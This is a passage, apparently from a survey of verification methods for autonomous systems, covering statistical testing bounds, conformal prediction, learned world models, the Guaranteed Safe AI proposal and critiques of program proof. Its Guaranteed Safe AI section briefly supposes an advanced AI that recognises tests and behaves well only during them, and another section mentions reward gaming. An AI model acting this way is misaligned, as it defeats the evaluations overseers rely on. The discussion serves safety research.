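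Engineers can still calculate a bound on the error rate when some tests fail. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) give the general rule, which they call the holdout method, in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*. After k failures in M tests, the bound is the largest error rate at which k or fewer failures would still have a probability of at least δ. One failure in 299 tests raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. Engineers have to fix the number of tests in advance, because the calculation doesn't hold if they stop as soon as the results look good.

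For a safety claim about a particular car, the test is the better tool. The learning guarantee would cover every network that the procedure might produce, but few projects could collect the 2.2 billion examples it requires. The test needs fewer examples but covers only the frozen network, so an updated network needs a new test.

### Designing from samples

In the scenario approach, engineers use the same samples to choose a design and to bound its failure rate, whereas a test can only accept or reject a finished design. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as the basis of much of the work on verifying systems whose equations are unknown.

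Suppose engineers want a rule for when to brake. They calculate the braking distance as a weighted sum of ten quantities, such as speed, speed squared, and the slope and wetness of the road, and must choose the ten weights. They record N scenarios and the distance the car needed in each. A computer then finds the weights that make the average braking distance as short as possible while leaving enough room in every recorded scenario.

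The theorem behind the method concerns new scenarios from the same range of conditions. With confidence at least 1 − β, the chosen rule fails in at most a share ε of them, provided that

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

where d is the number of values the engineers have to choose. For ε = 0.01, β = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, this comes to 200 × (13.8 + 10), or about 4,760 scenarios. An exact version of the formula needs almost a third fewer.

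There are infinitely many possible sets of ten weights, so the union bound over designs would be useless. The scenario approach does not need that bound because at most d of the scenarios determine the best design. In these scenarios the car has only just enough room, and the engineers could delete all the others without changing the design. If the engineers have only one value to choose, such as one braking distance for all conditions, the best choice is the largest distance that any scenario required. The exact formula then reduces to (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, the same condition as for testing a frozen network.

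This method needs relatively few extra scenarios to raise confidence. Reducing β from one in a million to one in ten billion adds only about 1,840 scenarios, whereas halving ε doubles the total.

The theorem also requires the problem to be convex, which means that if two sets of weights both work in a scenario, any average of the two must also work. This holds for the braking rule but not for the weights of a neural network, so the formula does not cover ordinary network training.

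Samari and colleagues describe how engineers use the approach to find certificates, such as barrier functions, for systems without a known model. Here ε limits the share of states in which the certificate's condition fails. A car passes through many states on each journey, so a condition that fails in 1% of states could affect far more than 1% of journeys. Assumptions about how smoothly the system behaves between samples, which belong to the third view, can rule out such failures.

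### From test errors to an error bound

Conformal prediction comes closer to providing the sensor bound that a braking proof needs. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes it as a way to turn any rough measure of a model's uncertainty into a rigorous one. The method works with any trained network and needs only a set of fresh examples, called the calibration set.

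Suppose engineers record 99 drives and note the camera system's largest error in measuring distance on each drive. The 95th smallest of these 99 errors might be 1.4 m. On the next drive under the same conditions, the largest error will be at most 1.4 m with a probability of at least 95%.

The proof is short. If the new drive comes from the same conditions as the 99 old ones, nothing distinguishes it from them, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 95th smallest old score only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a 5% chance. The proof requires no assumptions about how the network works or what pattern its errors follow, so it holds even for a poor network, although the bound will be larger.

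Engineers can then add 1.4 m to the braking condition, just as they would add 1 m for a known sensor error of 1 m, and the proof covers any drive on which the error stays within the bound. However, the bound would still be 1.4 m if the camera had completely missed a pedestrian on three of the 99 drives, because those three scores would rank at the top, in the 5% that the guarantee leaves out.

The 95% is an average over calibration sets as well as over drives. Engineers who collected another 99 drives would get a slightly different bound, which would cover a different share of future drives. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of that share. For 99 scores and a 95% target, it is Beta(95, 5), with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of calibration sets give a bound that covers less than 95% of future drives, and about one in forty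 gives a bound that covers less than 90%. With 999 scores, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 percentage points.

A manufacturer calibrates a car once and then sells it, so a guarantee that holds only on average over possible calibration sets is of little use. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) therefore uses a stricter PAC guarantee for a car that follows another. With confidence 1 − β over the calibration data, the bound that the car uses covers at least a fraction 1 − δ of new cases.

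Engineers get the stricter guarantee by choosing a higher score. With 99 drives, they would take the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th, and could then be 96% confident that it covers at least 95% of future drives. The cruise-control study uses a simpler but more conservative correction, which raises the rank by a fraction √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) of N, the number of scores. For 95% coverage with 95% confidence, it needs at least 600 scores.

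The three methods are closely related. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) derives results of conformal prediction from scenario optimization and the reverse, by treating the choice of a cut-off score as a scenario problem with one value to choose. Dietrich and colleagues compared all three methods on a simulated system with chaotic motion, using each to draw a region that contains the system's future state. With 1,500 samples and a β of one in a billion, testing on fresh samples gave an average error bound of 2.3%, against 2.8% for conformal prediction adjusted to use the same count of failures. They recommend fresh tests when engineers want a tight bound with few assumptions, and the scenario approach when engineers also have to find the design. In their view, conformal prediction is useful mainly for repairing a poor prediction, and engineers who want a PAC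 guarantee can make the same repair from fewer samples with the scenario approach.

### Why the average cannot become a promise for each case

An average over all roads does not show a passenger on a foggy night whether the car will stop on this road. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a doctor who predicts how patients will respond to a drug. The predictions could be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right for more than 95% of everyone else.

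Earlier work had shown that the obvious remedy, 95% coverage for every individual input, is impossible to achieve in a useful way without assumptions about the data. For quantities that vary continuously, such as speed or age, a finite sample almost never contains the exact value in question, so it cannot rule out that the outcome there could differ sharply from the outcomes nearby. A method that guarantees coverage at every value must therefore give intervals of infinite expected length. For the car, such an interval would in effect include every possible distance to the obstacle.

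Barber and colleagues then asked whether a weaker guarantee would work, namely 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to make the intervals wide enough to cover at least 99.5% of all cases. Then, even if every error falls in a single group of that size, the group's error rate is at most 0.5%/10%, or 5%. They proved that no method can do essentially better without further assumptions.

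The result depends on requiring coverage for every possible group. If engineers name a few groups in advance, such as day and night, they can calibrate separately for each, as Angelopoulos and Bates explain. Each group then needs at least 19 scores of its own for a 95% bound. The method does not guarantee coverage for a group that the engineers did not think of.

### From single frames to whole drives

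The guarantees so far apply to one approach or one drive, whereas tests of a camera network usually measure errors per image. Suppose a network misjudges one frame in a thousand and processes ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour. The union bound limits the probability of at least one error in an hour to 36,000 × 0.001 = 36, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

The error rate per frame is not enough to calculate the probability of an hour without errors, because that probability also depends on how the errors cluster. Suppose a car misjudges 0.1% of frames. If the errors are independent, an hour without any is practically impossible. If they all come together, for example whenever low sun blinds the camera, 99.9% of hours could be free of errors, with every frame wrong in the rest. Consecutive errors are also harder to recover from. A car can correct itself a tenth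 of a second after misjudging one frame, but may not have time after misjudging twenty in a row.

One solution is to treat a whole run as a single sample, as in the camera example above, which scored each drive by its largest error. *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026) does this for a controller that keeps a power grid's frequency stable. The controller selects during operation when to rely on the guarantee, and a bound that held 95% of the time at each separate moment could fail at exactly the moments selected. Scoring each run by its worst moment gives a bound that holds throughout the run.

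*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite et al., 2025) combines bounds on whole runs with a proof. The equations of motion and the controller are known, but there is no usable model of the camera, so the paper uses conformal prediction to bound the network's error. It then computes every state the system could reach if the error stays within the bound. If none of those states is dangerous, the system is safe on at least 95% of runs. Applying the union bound to a run of 90 steps would have required 99.94% coverage at each step, and bounds that wide would have made the set of reachable states too large to be useful.

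Their main improvement is to let the bound vary with the system's position, because a sensor may work well on a straight stretch and badly near a corner. One test used a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses laser scans to steer round a corner. The analysis showed, at the 95% level, that the car stays more than 20 cm from the walls. In the version with the most regions, the bounds held on 97.5% of 2,000 test runs. The computation took about 200 hours to cover five seconds of driving (50 time steps).

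### Combining guarantees for the parts of a system

When engineers test whole runs, any change to the system invalidates all the results. They also waste effort on parts that would be easier to verify separately. Bensalem and colleagues propose verifying a system in two steps. Engineers first analyse and test the whole system to see how its components affect one another. They then analyse the learned components in detail and work out how the statistical guarantees for these components carry over to the system.

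Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a neural network alone can be given a strong enough guarantee, so they pair it with a runtime monitor. The monitor groups past inputs into boxes by how similarly the network represents them internally. The system accepts the network's answer when a new input falls into a box of inputs that the network handled well, and rejects it when the input falls into a box of inputs that it handled badly. The past inputs in each box give a PAC bound on the error there, and a second bound covers how reliably the monitor recognises inputs that belong to the boxes. The monitor's usefulness depends on how many inputs it can accept. Bensalem and colleagues leave the formula that combines these bounds to future work.

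*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines guarantees. Engineers divide the system into components and write a contract for each, with an assumption and a guarantee. The contract for the brakes, for example, might be that if the controller commands full braking, the car slows down by at least a certain amount. Engineers can support a contract with a proof in Lean, simulated tests or an openly stated assumption. The tool then calculates a guarantee for the whole system and lists the evidence for each part of it.

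If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold together with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. For example, if the brakes meet their contract 99% of the time and the sensors meet theirs 96% of the time, both do so at least 95% of the time. This is the union bound again, but it now adds the failure rates of a few components instead of 36,000 frames. The confidence levels multiply if the evidence for each contract is independent.

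Vin and colleagues tested the tool on a simulated emergency braking system that must keep a car a safe distance from the one ahead. The system measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle reading. They assume that the radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy when the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser's manufacturer does so when there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both conditions hold, the radar and laser readings are accurate, so the middle reading must be accurate too, whatever the camera's reading. A proof therefore covers these situations, 35% of the total, and the tool uses its whole testing budget on the other 65%.

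After eight hours of simulation, the tool established with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the system as a whole for the same time gave only 91.55%, a figure the combined method beat in 15 minutes. Most of the gain probably comes from what the engineers assumed or proved instead of testing, so the result depends heavily on the sensor manufacturers being right. The time saved on simulation is too small to explain the gain, since skipping 35% of situations lets the tool cover only about 1.5 times as many in the same time.

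In a second case study, a simulated drone had to fly along a wall in wind without coming too close to the wall or the ground. Proofs and assumptions covered 53% of the situations. After eight hours, the combined method showed that the drone would succeed on at least 99.81% of flights, against 99.61% for whole-system testing, both with 99.9% confidence. This cut the upper bound on the failure rate by about half, from 0.39% to 0.19%. People took a long time to write the braking system's proofs by hand, but an AI coding assistant wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes, and Lean checked them.

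Both systems are simplified, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. The braking bound of 94.59% is also far below what the public would accept, because it allows the car to get too close in about one case in 18. The method's main achievement is that anyone who doubts the final number can see what engineers proved, what they tested and what they assumed to reach it.

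### The failures that the bound permits

A system can meet a limit on its failure rate and still fail every time in one rare kind of situation. Suppose that a child steps into the road on 0.5% of approaches. A car that hit every one of these children and stopped in time on every other approach would satisfy the specification "fails on at most 1% of approaches". Tests might also miss the problem, because a random sample of 299 approaches has a 22% chance of including none in which a child steps out.

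Engineers can write and test a separate requirement for children. To collect 299 such approaches from ordinary driving, they would need a sample of about 60,000, though they could stage the situations on a test track or in simulation. The same would apply to cyclists, wheelchair users and fallen motorcyclists, and to each of these groups at night. Engineers can add as many requirements as they can think of and test, but Barber and colleagues proved that they cannot cover every group at once without much wider margins or further assumptions.

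Samari and colleagues make the same objection to the scenario approach. It ensures that a design works in most situations, but it cannot exclude rare violations that may be critical. They note that this is unacceptable in some safety-critical applications. How much this limitation matters depends on what happens when the component fails. If a wrong answer only triggers full braking on an empty road, an error rate of one in a hundred may be tolerable. If no other safeguard would prevent a collision, engineers need a far lower rate, which requires proportionally more tests.

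The probabilistic claim is also harder to refute. A single crash disproves "the car always stops in time" but is compatible with "the car fails on at most 1% of approaches", so investigators would have to observe many more approaches to tell whether the second claim was wrong.

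## Third view: learn an environment model and verify against it

The braking proof failed on the wet road because engineers had fixed the braking rate at 5 m/s² before the car drove there. But a car can measure how quickly it slows down, and people who hold the third view want to use such measurements to build the environment model and keep it up to date. The specification, "never touches an obstacle", stays as the engineers wrote it in logic. If this works, engineers get a proof that covers every behaviour allowed by a model of current road conditions.

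### A loop of learning and checking

Delgrange describes a framework in which a system learns and verifies in a continuous loop. His example is a warehouse robot that has to deliver packages without hitting workers or other robots.

The loop begins with the specification, which a program translates into a reward. Engineers usually tune rewards by hand, and the robot may then find a way to earn reward without doing what they intended. Translating the specification avoids this, but learning from a reward that captures all of LTL is intractable in general. Delgrange therefore favours a discounted logic, in which events count for less the later they happen. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, then after 459 steps all later steps together carry less than 1% of the total weight. A finite run can therefore determine almost completely how well the robot meets the specification, and the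 logic is PAC-learnable. However, discounting slightly changes the specification, because a collision far in the future hardly matters.

While the robot practises, it learns an environment model, which Delgrange calls a world model. It groups its sensor readings into abstract states, such as "in the main corridor, carrying a package, worker nearby", and estimates how likely each state is to follow another. The robot chooses its actions based on these abstract states instead of the raw readings. A simulator to practise in is enough, so nobody has to write down the equations of motion.

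A model checker, a program that analyses all the behaviours of such a model, then determines whether the robot meets the specification, or calculates the probability that it does. This result applies only to the model, so the framework also estimates the abstraction error, the difference between the model's predictions and the real environment. The learner receives both results. If the safety margin is too small or the model too unreliable, the verifier can reject an update to the controller, send the robot to collect more data, or have the model refined.

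Suppose the robot has trained mostly in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe and earns a high reward, but the robot has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it. A model checker would approve the route because the model contains no forklifts. Only the abstraction error can reveal that the model has too little data on that part of the building. The verifier then marks the shortcut as uncertified, which means that there are no grounds to call it safe, not that it is dangerous.

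Delgrange presents the complete loop as a research agenda, without experiments. He and his colleagues had already shown that a system can learn a world model with a measurable abstraction error. But he writes that current estimates of this error are conservative and often assume a fixed distribution of data or a fully explored environment. A robot that has just found a new shortcut violates both assumptions. Error estimation is therefore one of the least developed parts of the framework, although it matters most in his example.

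### Carrying a proof over to the real system

A proof about an inaccurate model can still apply to the real car if engineers know how large the model's error can be. Suppose measurements on today's road give a braking rate of 5 m/s², with an error of at most 1 m/s². The true rate is between 4 and 6 m/s². At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 400/8 = 50 m to stop, and stronger braking shortens this distance. If the engineers prove the rule for 4 m/s², the proof therefore covers every rate in the range.

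The engineers can also leave the model at 5 m/s² and change the specification. In the model the car stops after 40 m, but the real car may travel up to 10 m further. They therefore prove that in the model the car always stays more than 10 m from the obstacle. This margin covers the model's error, and the car again has to start braking 50 m away. This method is useful when a model is too complicated for anyone to identify its worst case, because it needs only a bound on how far the real system's behavior can deviate from the model's.

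Many methods in the survey by Samari and colleagues work this way. They divide the possible states of a system into a finite number of cells, compute a controller for this simplified system, and translate it back to the original with a guaranteed error bound. The simplified system, called an abstraction, is sound if every controller that works on it also works on the real system. A controller that works on the real system may still not work on a sound abstraction. For example, with only 45 m of road, the proof that assumes braking of 4 m/s² fails, although a car whose brakes actually supply 5 m/s² would stop in time.

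If the model contains probabilities, engineers can replace each one with a range. They might estimate the chance of a skid at 5% and conclude from their data that it lies between 3% and 8%. The model checker then uses the least favourable value in the range. But small errors add up over a run. If the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most 0.001 at each step, its probability of a collision within 50 steps can be off by as much as 0.05. A calculated risk of 1% could be a real risk of 6%. After 1,000 steps the possible error reaches 1, so the calculation no longer limits what the real risk could be.

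Akametalu's quadrotor experiment showed on real hardware, though on a small scale, that a system can learn such an error bound while it operates. But a proof that uses the bound holds only while the bound is true. If rain reduces the braking rate to 3 m/s², a car that begins to brake 50 m from an obstacle still hits it, because it needs 67 m to stop. Samari and colleagues warn that the mismatch between a learned model and the real system remains difficult to quantify, and that methods for learning models of nonlinear systems have notable limitations. They concentrate on methods that build an abstraction or a certificate directly from data. Those methods also need an assumption that connects the situations engineers measured with the ones they did not.

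### What the error bound rests on

One such assumption is a limit on how abruptly the system's behaviour can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose engineers want to show that a car stops within 42 m from any speed up to 20 m/s. They don't know the formula for stopping distance, but they know it grows by at most 4 m for each additional 1 m/s of speed, so L = 4.

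They divide the range of speeds into 20 cells, each 1 m/s wide, and run one test in the middle of each, at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 19.5 m/s. The longest stopping distance they measure is 38 m, at 19.5 m/s. Every speed they skipped is within 0.5 m/s of one they tested, so its stopping distance can be at most 4 × 0.5 = 2 m longer than the measured one. The car therefore stops within 40 m from every speed in the range. The general condition in the survey is

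μ + Lρ ≤ 0

where μ is the worst result among the tests, measured as the amount by which it exceeds the limit, and ρ is the greatest distance from any possible state to the nearest test. Here μ = 38 − 42 = −4 and Lρ = 2, so the sum is −2 and the condition holds.

This method's guarantee covers every speed, whereas the scenario approach allows the car to fail at some share of speeds. If the same test always gives the same result, the guarantee doesn't need a confidence level either. If engineers choose the test speeds at random instead of on a grid, the guarantee can still cover every speed, but only with a stated confidence.

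The number of tests becomes impractical when more than a few quantities matter. If the slope of the road also affects the stopping distance, and the engineers divide the slopes into 20 cells as well, they need a test for each combination, or 400 tests. Each additional quantity multiplies the number by 20, so d quantities require 20^d tests. Six require 64 million, which would take more than 120 years at one test a minute. The actual number is even higher, because the corners of a cell lie further from its centre as the number of dimensions grows, so the cells have to be smaller. Samari and colleagues consider these methods suitable mainly for simulators, where engineers can restart the system from any state.

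Engineers also have to know the value of L. In *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, Zhang and Soudjani (2025) estimate it from data, together with the transition probabilities of the abstract model. They prove that under certain assumptions the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3+d)), where n is the amount of data and d the number of state variables. Halving the error therefore takes 2^(3+d) times as much data, which is 32 times for their two-variable running example and 512 times for a six-variable system. The rate is also asymptotic (it describes how the error falls as the data grow without limit), so engineers can't use it alone to determine how large the error is with the data they have.

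Knowing more about a system's structure can greatly reduce the amount of data needed to learn a model of it. Suppose engineers know that a car's next speed is a times its present speed plus c times the brake pressure, but do not know a or c. The car coasts for one step and slows from 20 to 19.8 m/s, so a is 0.99. In the next step the driver applies one unit of brake pressure, and the car slows from 19.8 to 19.1 m/s. Coasting alone would have left it at 19.6 m/s, so c is about −0.5. These two steps determine the model. If the driver had never braked, the data would contain no information about c. Samari and colleagues state a condition on the data that rules out such cases.

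For a linear system like this one, with n state variables and m inputs, the data must cover at least n + m steps. A system with six variables and two inputs could need as few as eight steps from a single drive, whereas a grid with 20 cells per quantity would need 25.6 billion separate tests. The guarantee again has no exceptions if the measurements contain no noise. If they are noisy, engineers can get a similar result when they know a limit on the size of the noise.

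Monotonicity is another useful kind of structure. In a monotone system, states stay in the order they start in. If engineers know that starting faster never shortens a car's stopping distance, one test at 20 m/s covers all lower speeds, and they don't need L.

These savings depend on what the engineers already know about the system. Eight steps are enough only if the system really is linear, and tyres stop behaving linearly near the limit of their grip, where emergency braking takes place. The engineers still have to assume the form of the equation, though they no longer have to assume the braking rate in it.

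### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious version of the third view concerns advanced AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers should give such systems quantitative safety guarantees. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model.

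The world model is necessary because harm is an effect on the world, and without a model engineers can prove only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. It doesn't have to predict these effects exactly, but where feasible it should over-approximate them, which means allowing for everything that could happen and possibly more. For example, it might include any braking deceleration between 4 and 6 m/s². The paper calls this kind of uncertainty Knightian, meaning that engineers know the range of a quantity but not how likely each value is.

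The word "guaranteed" covers several strengths of evidence. The strongest is a proof that the system never violates the specification. The verifier may instead establish an upper limit on the probability of a violation. If it can do neither, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of that limit that converges on the correct value as the verifier uses more computing power.

They argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in very capable systems. One reason is that the system may change the conditions in which people use it. For example, people who are used to driverless cars might drive more aggressively around them, and a record of a million safe miles would then no longer apply. An advanced AI system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only during tests.

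### Whether anyone can build the world model

The main published criticism is that nobody can build world models good enough for such guarantees. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that no engineered system in use comes with a proof of how it will behave in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this ruled out only certain faults in the program. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, and the proofs did not address the rest.

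Dickson argues that the threats that worry AI safety researchers most are much harder to model than a landing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using their approach to limit the risk from machines that synthesise DNA. In Dickson's view, predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Even with a perfect simulator, researchers would lack the data to start it. A Google project took several years to map about a millionth of a human brain.

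Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, replied in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be sound without being exact. She argues that researchers could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a body. They could check each protein of the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus is not infectious. The check would be conservative, so it would also reject some harmless and useful products, such as certain gene therapies. As further protection, she would add a runtime monitor and a backup controller.

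The braking proof supports Ammann's general point, since it relies on a lower limit for the braking rate and doesn't model brake pads or tyre rubber. The virus example is less convincing. A braking limit that is too cautious only makes the car keep a longer distance, but a protein model that misses one real interaction could lead to a dangerous virus being certified as safe. The check also covers only one route to harm, whereas Dickson mentions others, such as inserting DNA directly into human cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

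Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, defends a much narrower goal for DNA synthesis. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and engineers would prove that a DNA synthesis machine cannot make anything else. The proof requires a model of the machine and of how someone might tamper with it, but not of the human body, because the board makes the biological judgements.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called the research programme "vaporware" and dismissed the idea that anyone could find over-approximations that are both sound and informative. A model that allows for almost anything is easily sound, but it is no more useful than the braking rule for ice, which kept the car 200 m from every obstacle. Ammann gives an example of the opposite problem. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation fitted to data, which represented the bat's soft rubber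 as three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it has no certified error bound, so no proof about it would carry over to the real table.

Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates cite the dangers of general AI to show why guarantees matter, but turn to well-understood, closed domains to show that guarantees are feasible. Ammann largely accepts this limit on scope. She considers the approach best suited to domains with a solid scientific basis and no chaotic dynamics, such as power grids and supply chains. She does not think it is promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do.

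### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was meant to be the largest test of these ideas. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials while a "gatekeeper" checked its outputs against a world model and a specification. ARIA set aside £18 million for a team to develop the machine learning this required.

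ARIA cancelled that part in late 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities without a dedicated team. ARIA later also dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications but let the first-round projects finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page from mid-2026, the team on one of these projects interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. The page does not report a safety guarantee for a working supply chain.

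In May 2026, Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The plan moves the £18 million to an open-source toolkit with which teams of AI agents would write models, specifications and proofs for people to audit. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in 2027. As of December 2026, on its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA is inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will then try to break the software. The theoretical work also continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active groups studying subjects such as certificates for temporal logic and the certification of AI agents. Their task is to define the languages in which people and AI systems will later write world models.

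The choice of cybersecurity has a good precedent. In an earlier US military research programme, attackers failed to defeat formally verified software on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. But software is the domain where engineers have least need to learn an environment model from data, because the program code already specifies what the computer should do. Success there would show that AI can help produce larger proofs with less effort. It would provide much less evidence that a system can learn a sound model of a wet road or a busy warehouse, which the third view requires.

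## Fourth view: proofs describe models, not machines in the world

The first three views all depend on a description of the world, whether a braking rate, a range of test conditions or a model learned from data. People who hold the fourth view point out that no proof can show such a description is true, and conclude that the contrast between exact proofs and vague learning is overstated. A proved controller and a trained one both run on physical machines, in surroundings that nobody has described completely, and only experience can show whether either works there.

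### Smith: every model leaves something out

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officials who assessed the report did not believe it, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York at the time. The radar had picked up the rising moon, which the system's designers had not allowed for. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argues that there is no reason to think a proof of the warning program would have revealed the problem. His argument runs roughly as follows:

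1. Every program works with a model of its surroundings, and every model leaves something out.
2. Engineers write both the program and its specification in the terms of that model.
3. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program meets the specification.
4. The machine acts in the real world, including the parts that the model leaves out.
5. The proof therefore cannot show that the machine will do what people want.

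Smith once saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction when the lights turned green for the crossing traffic. The designers had assumed that vehicles cross faster than the tractor did. They could have given a valid proof that the lights leave enough time for every vehicle in their model.

A specification can also fail to express what people want. Smith imagines a program that has to find two numbers whose product is a given number C. A program that always answers 1 and C provably meets this specification, but a user who enters 14 and hopes for 2 and 7 gets 1 and 14. If the engineers exclude 1, the program can still answer −1 and −14. Smith wants computer scientists to say that such proofs establish "relative consistency" rather than "correctness", because they show only that two descriptions agree.

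He sees some value in the proofs, because engineers who attempt one have to spell out their model and often find mistakes while doing so. But he thinks a proof can at best add to experience of the system in real use. He makes the same point about simulation. A simulated road is a model, so even a million simulated drives cannot test what the model leaves out.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson came to a similar conclusion from studying accidents. In a 2020 column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she writes that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. If so, proving that the software met its requirements would not have prevented most of these accidents.

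### Fetzer: a running program is a physical process

The philosopher James Fetzer drew a stronger conclusion in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that verification could not, even in theory, be a generally applicable and completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform. One of his targets was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had called programming an exact science and held that people could work out all the consequences of running a program by deduction. The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), reports a summary of the argument by three of Fetzer's critics. With Fetzer's reasons for the middle step written out, it runs:

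1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee mathematically how a program will perform.
2. Mathematical proof gives certainty only about abstract things, such as algorithms.
3. A program running on a computer is a physical process, and people can learn how it behaves only from experience, which never gives certainty.
4. Nobody can therefore provide the guarantee, and there is little to gain and much to lose from trying.

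Fetzer called the summary reasonable, provided that the stated purpose was understood as the one supporters of verification endorse. His argument applies even if the engineers have described the road perfectly, because a faulty memory chip could still make a braking controller that was proved correct release the brakes.

The claim that verification is impossible is too strong if taken literally. In *Fetzer*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) points out that a specification can be true whatever happens, in which case one step of logic proves that a real program meets it. But a specification that every program meets gives no assurance about any particular program.

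Barwise has a more useful answer, which accepts the gap between mathematics and physical computers but points out that a similar gap exists wherever people apply mathematics. Geometry is about perfect lines, but surveyors still use it to measure fields. Its theorems are close to the truth about a field if its axioms are, and surveyors have good evidence that the axioms are. Barwise thinks people have similarly good evidence for their models of computers, since they built the machines and know how they work. On this account, Fetzer is right that a proof cannot make anyone certain about a machine, but wrong to conclude that the effort is wasted.

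### What a proof does with doubt

Researchers in formal methods usually reply that a proof makes its assumptions explicit, so engineers can check them. With the braking proof, engineers can measure on a test track whether the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s², instead of having to determine whether it will stop in time from every speed and distance.

The Viper microprocessor shows how far this reply holds. Britain's Ministry of Defence developed it for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations, and Avra Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* describes her work on proving parts of its design correct. She had to assume, for example, that nobody resets the chip while it is processing an instruction. Such assumptions appear in the formal theorem as conditions that anyone can read, but they are easily left out of advertisements. Sellers were marketing Viper as a verified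 chip while one of the main proofs was unfinished.

Cohn also found errors in two of the formal descriptions of Viper, although the manufactured chips did not seem to have them. In her own first description of one diagram, she swapped the names of two lines. She derived plausible results from it and discovered the mistake only later, by chance inspection. Her deductions were valid, so they could not have revealed the error. She concludes that we can verify only descriptions of a chip and of a designer's intention, not the chip or the intention itself.

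For software, the remaining gap appears to be small. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, asked one of the people behind seL4, a fully verified operating-system kernel, what they still test. They test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations outside the proof, timing, how the kernel works with other software, and whether the specification is what they intended. Paulson also mentions researchers who found bugs in the C compiler CompCert, but only in its unverified parts. He concludes that people do not find bugs in verified code. He thinks testing alone would be a poor substitute for proof because software that works in one case can fail in a very similar one.

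Those who give this reply concede that every proof about a machine is conditional, and that someone has to check the conditions by observation. Whoever checks them also has to notice what they are. The braking proof, for example, assumes that the obstacle stands still. The theorem need not state this assumption, because it is implicit in the equation by which d shrinks at the rate v, so a reader could easily miss it.

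Barwise concedes even more about the surroundings of a computer. He attributes many supposed program errors to situations that the designers did not anticipate. A model of the users might have to include their beliefs, wishes and physical abilities, and he considers a computer, or even the solar system, easy to model by comparison. Smith's argument, applied to a car among pedestrians, is therefore much stronger than Fetzer's, applied to the chip inside the car.

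### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

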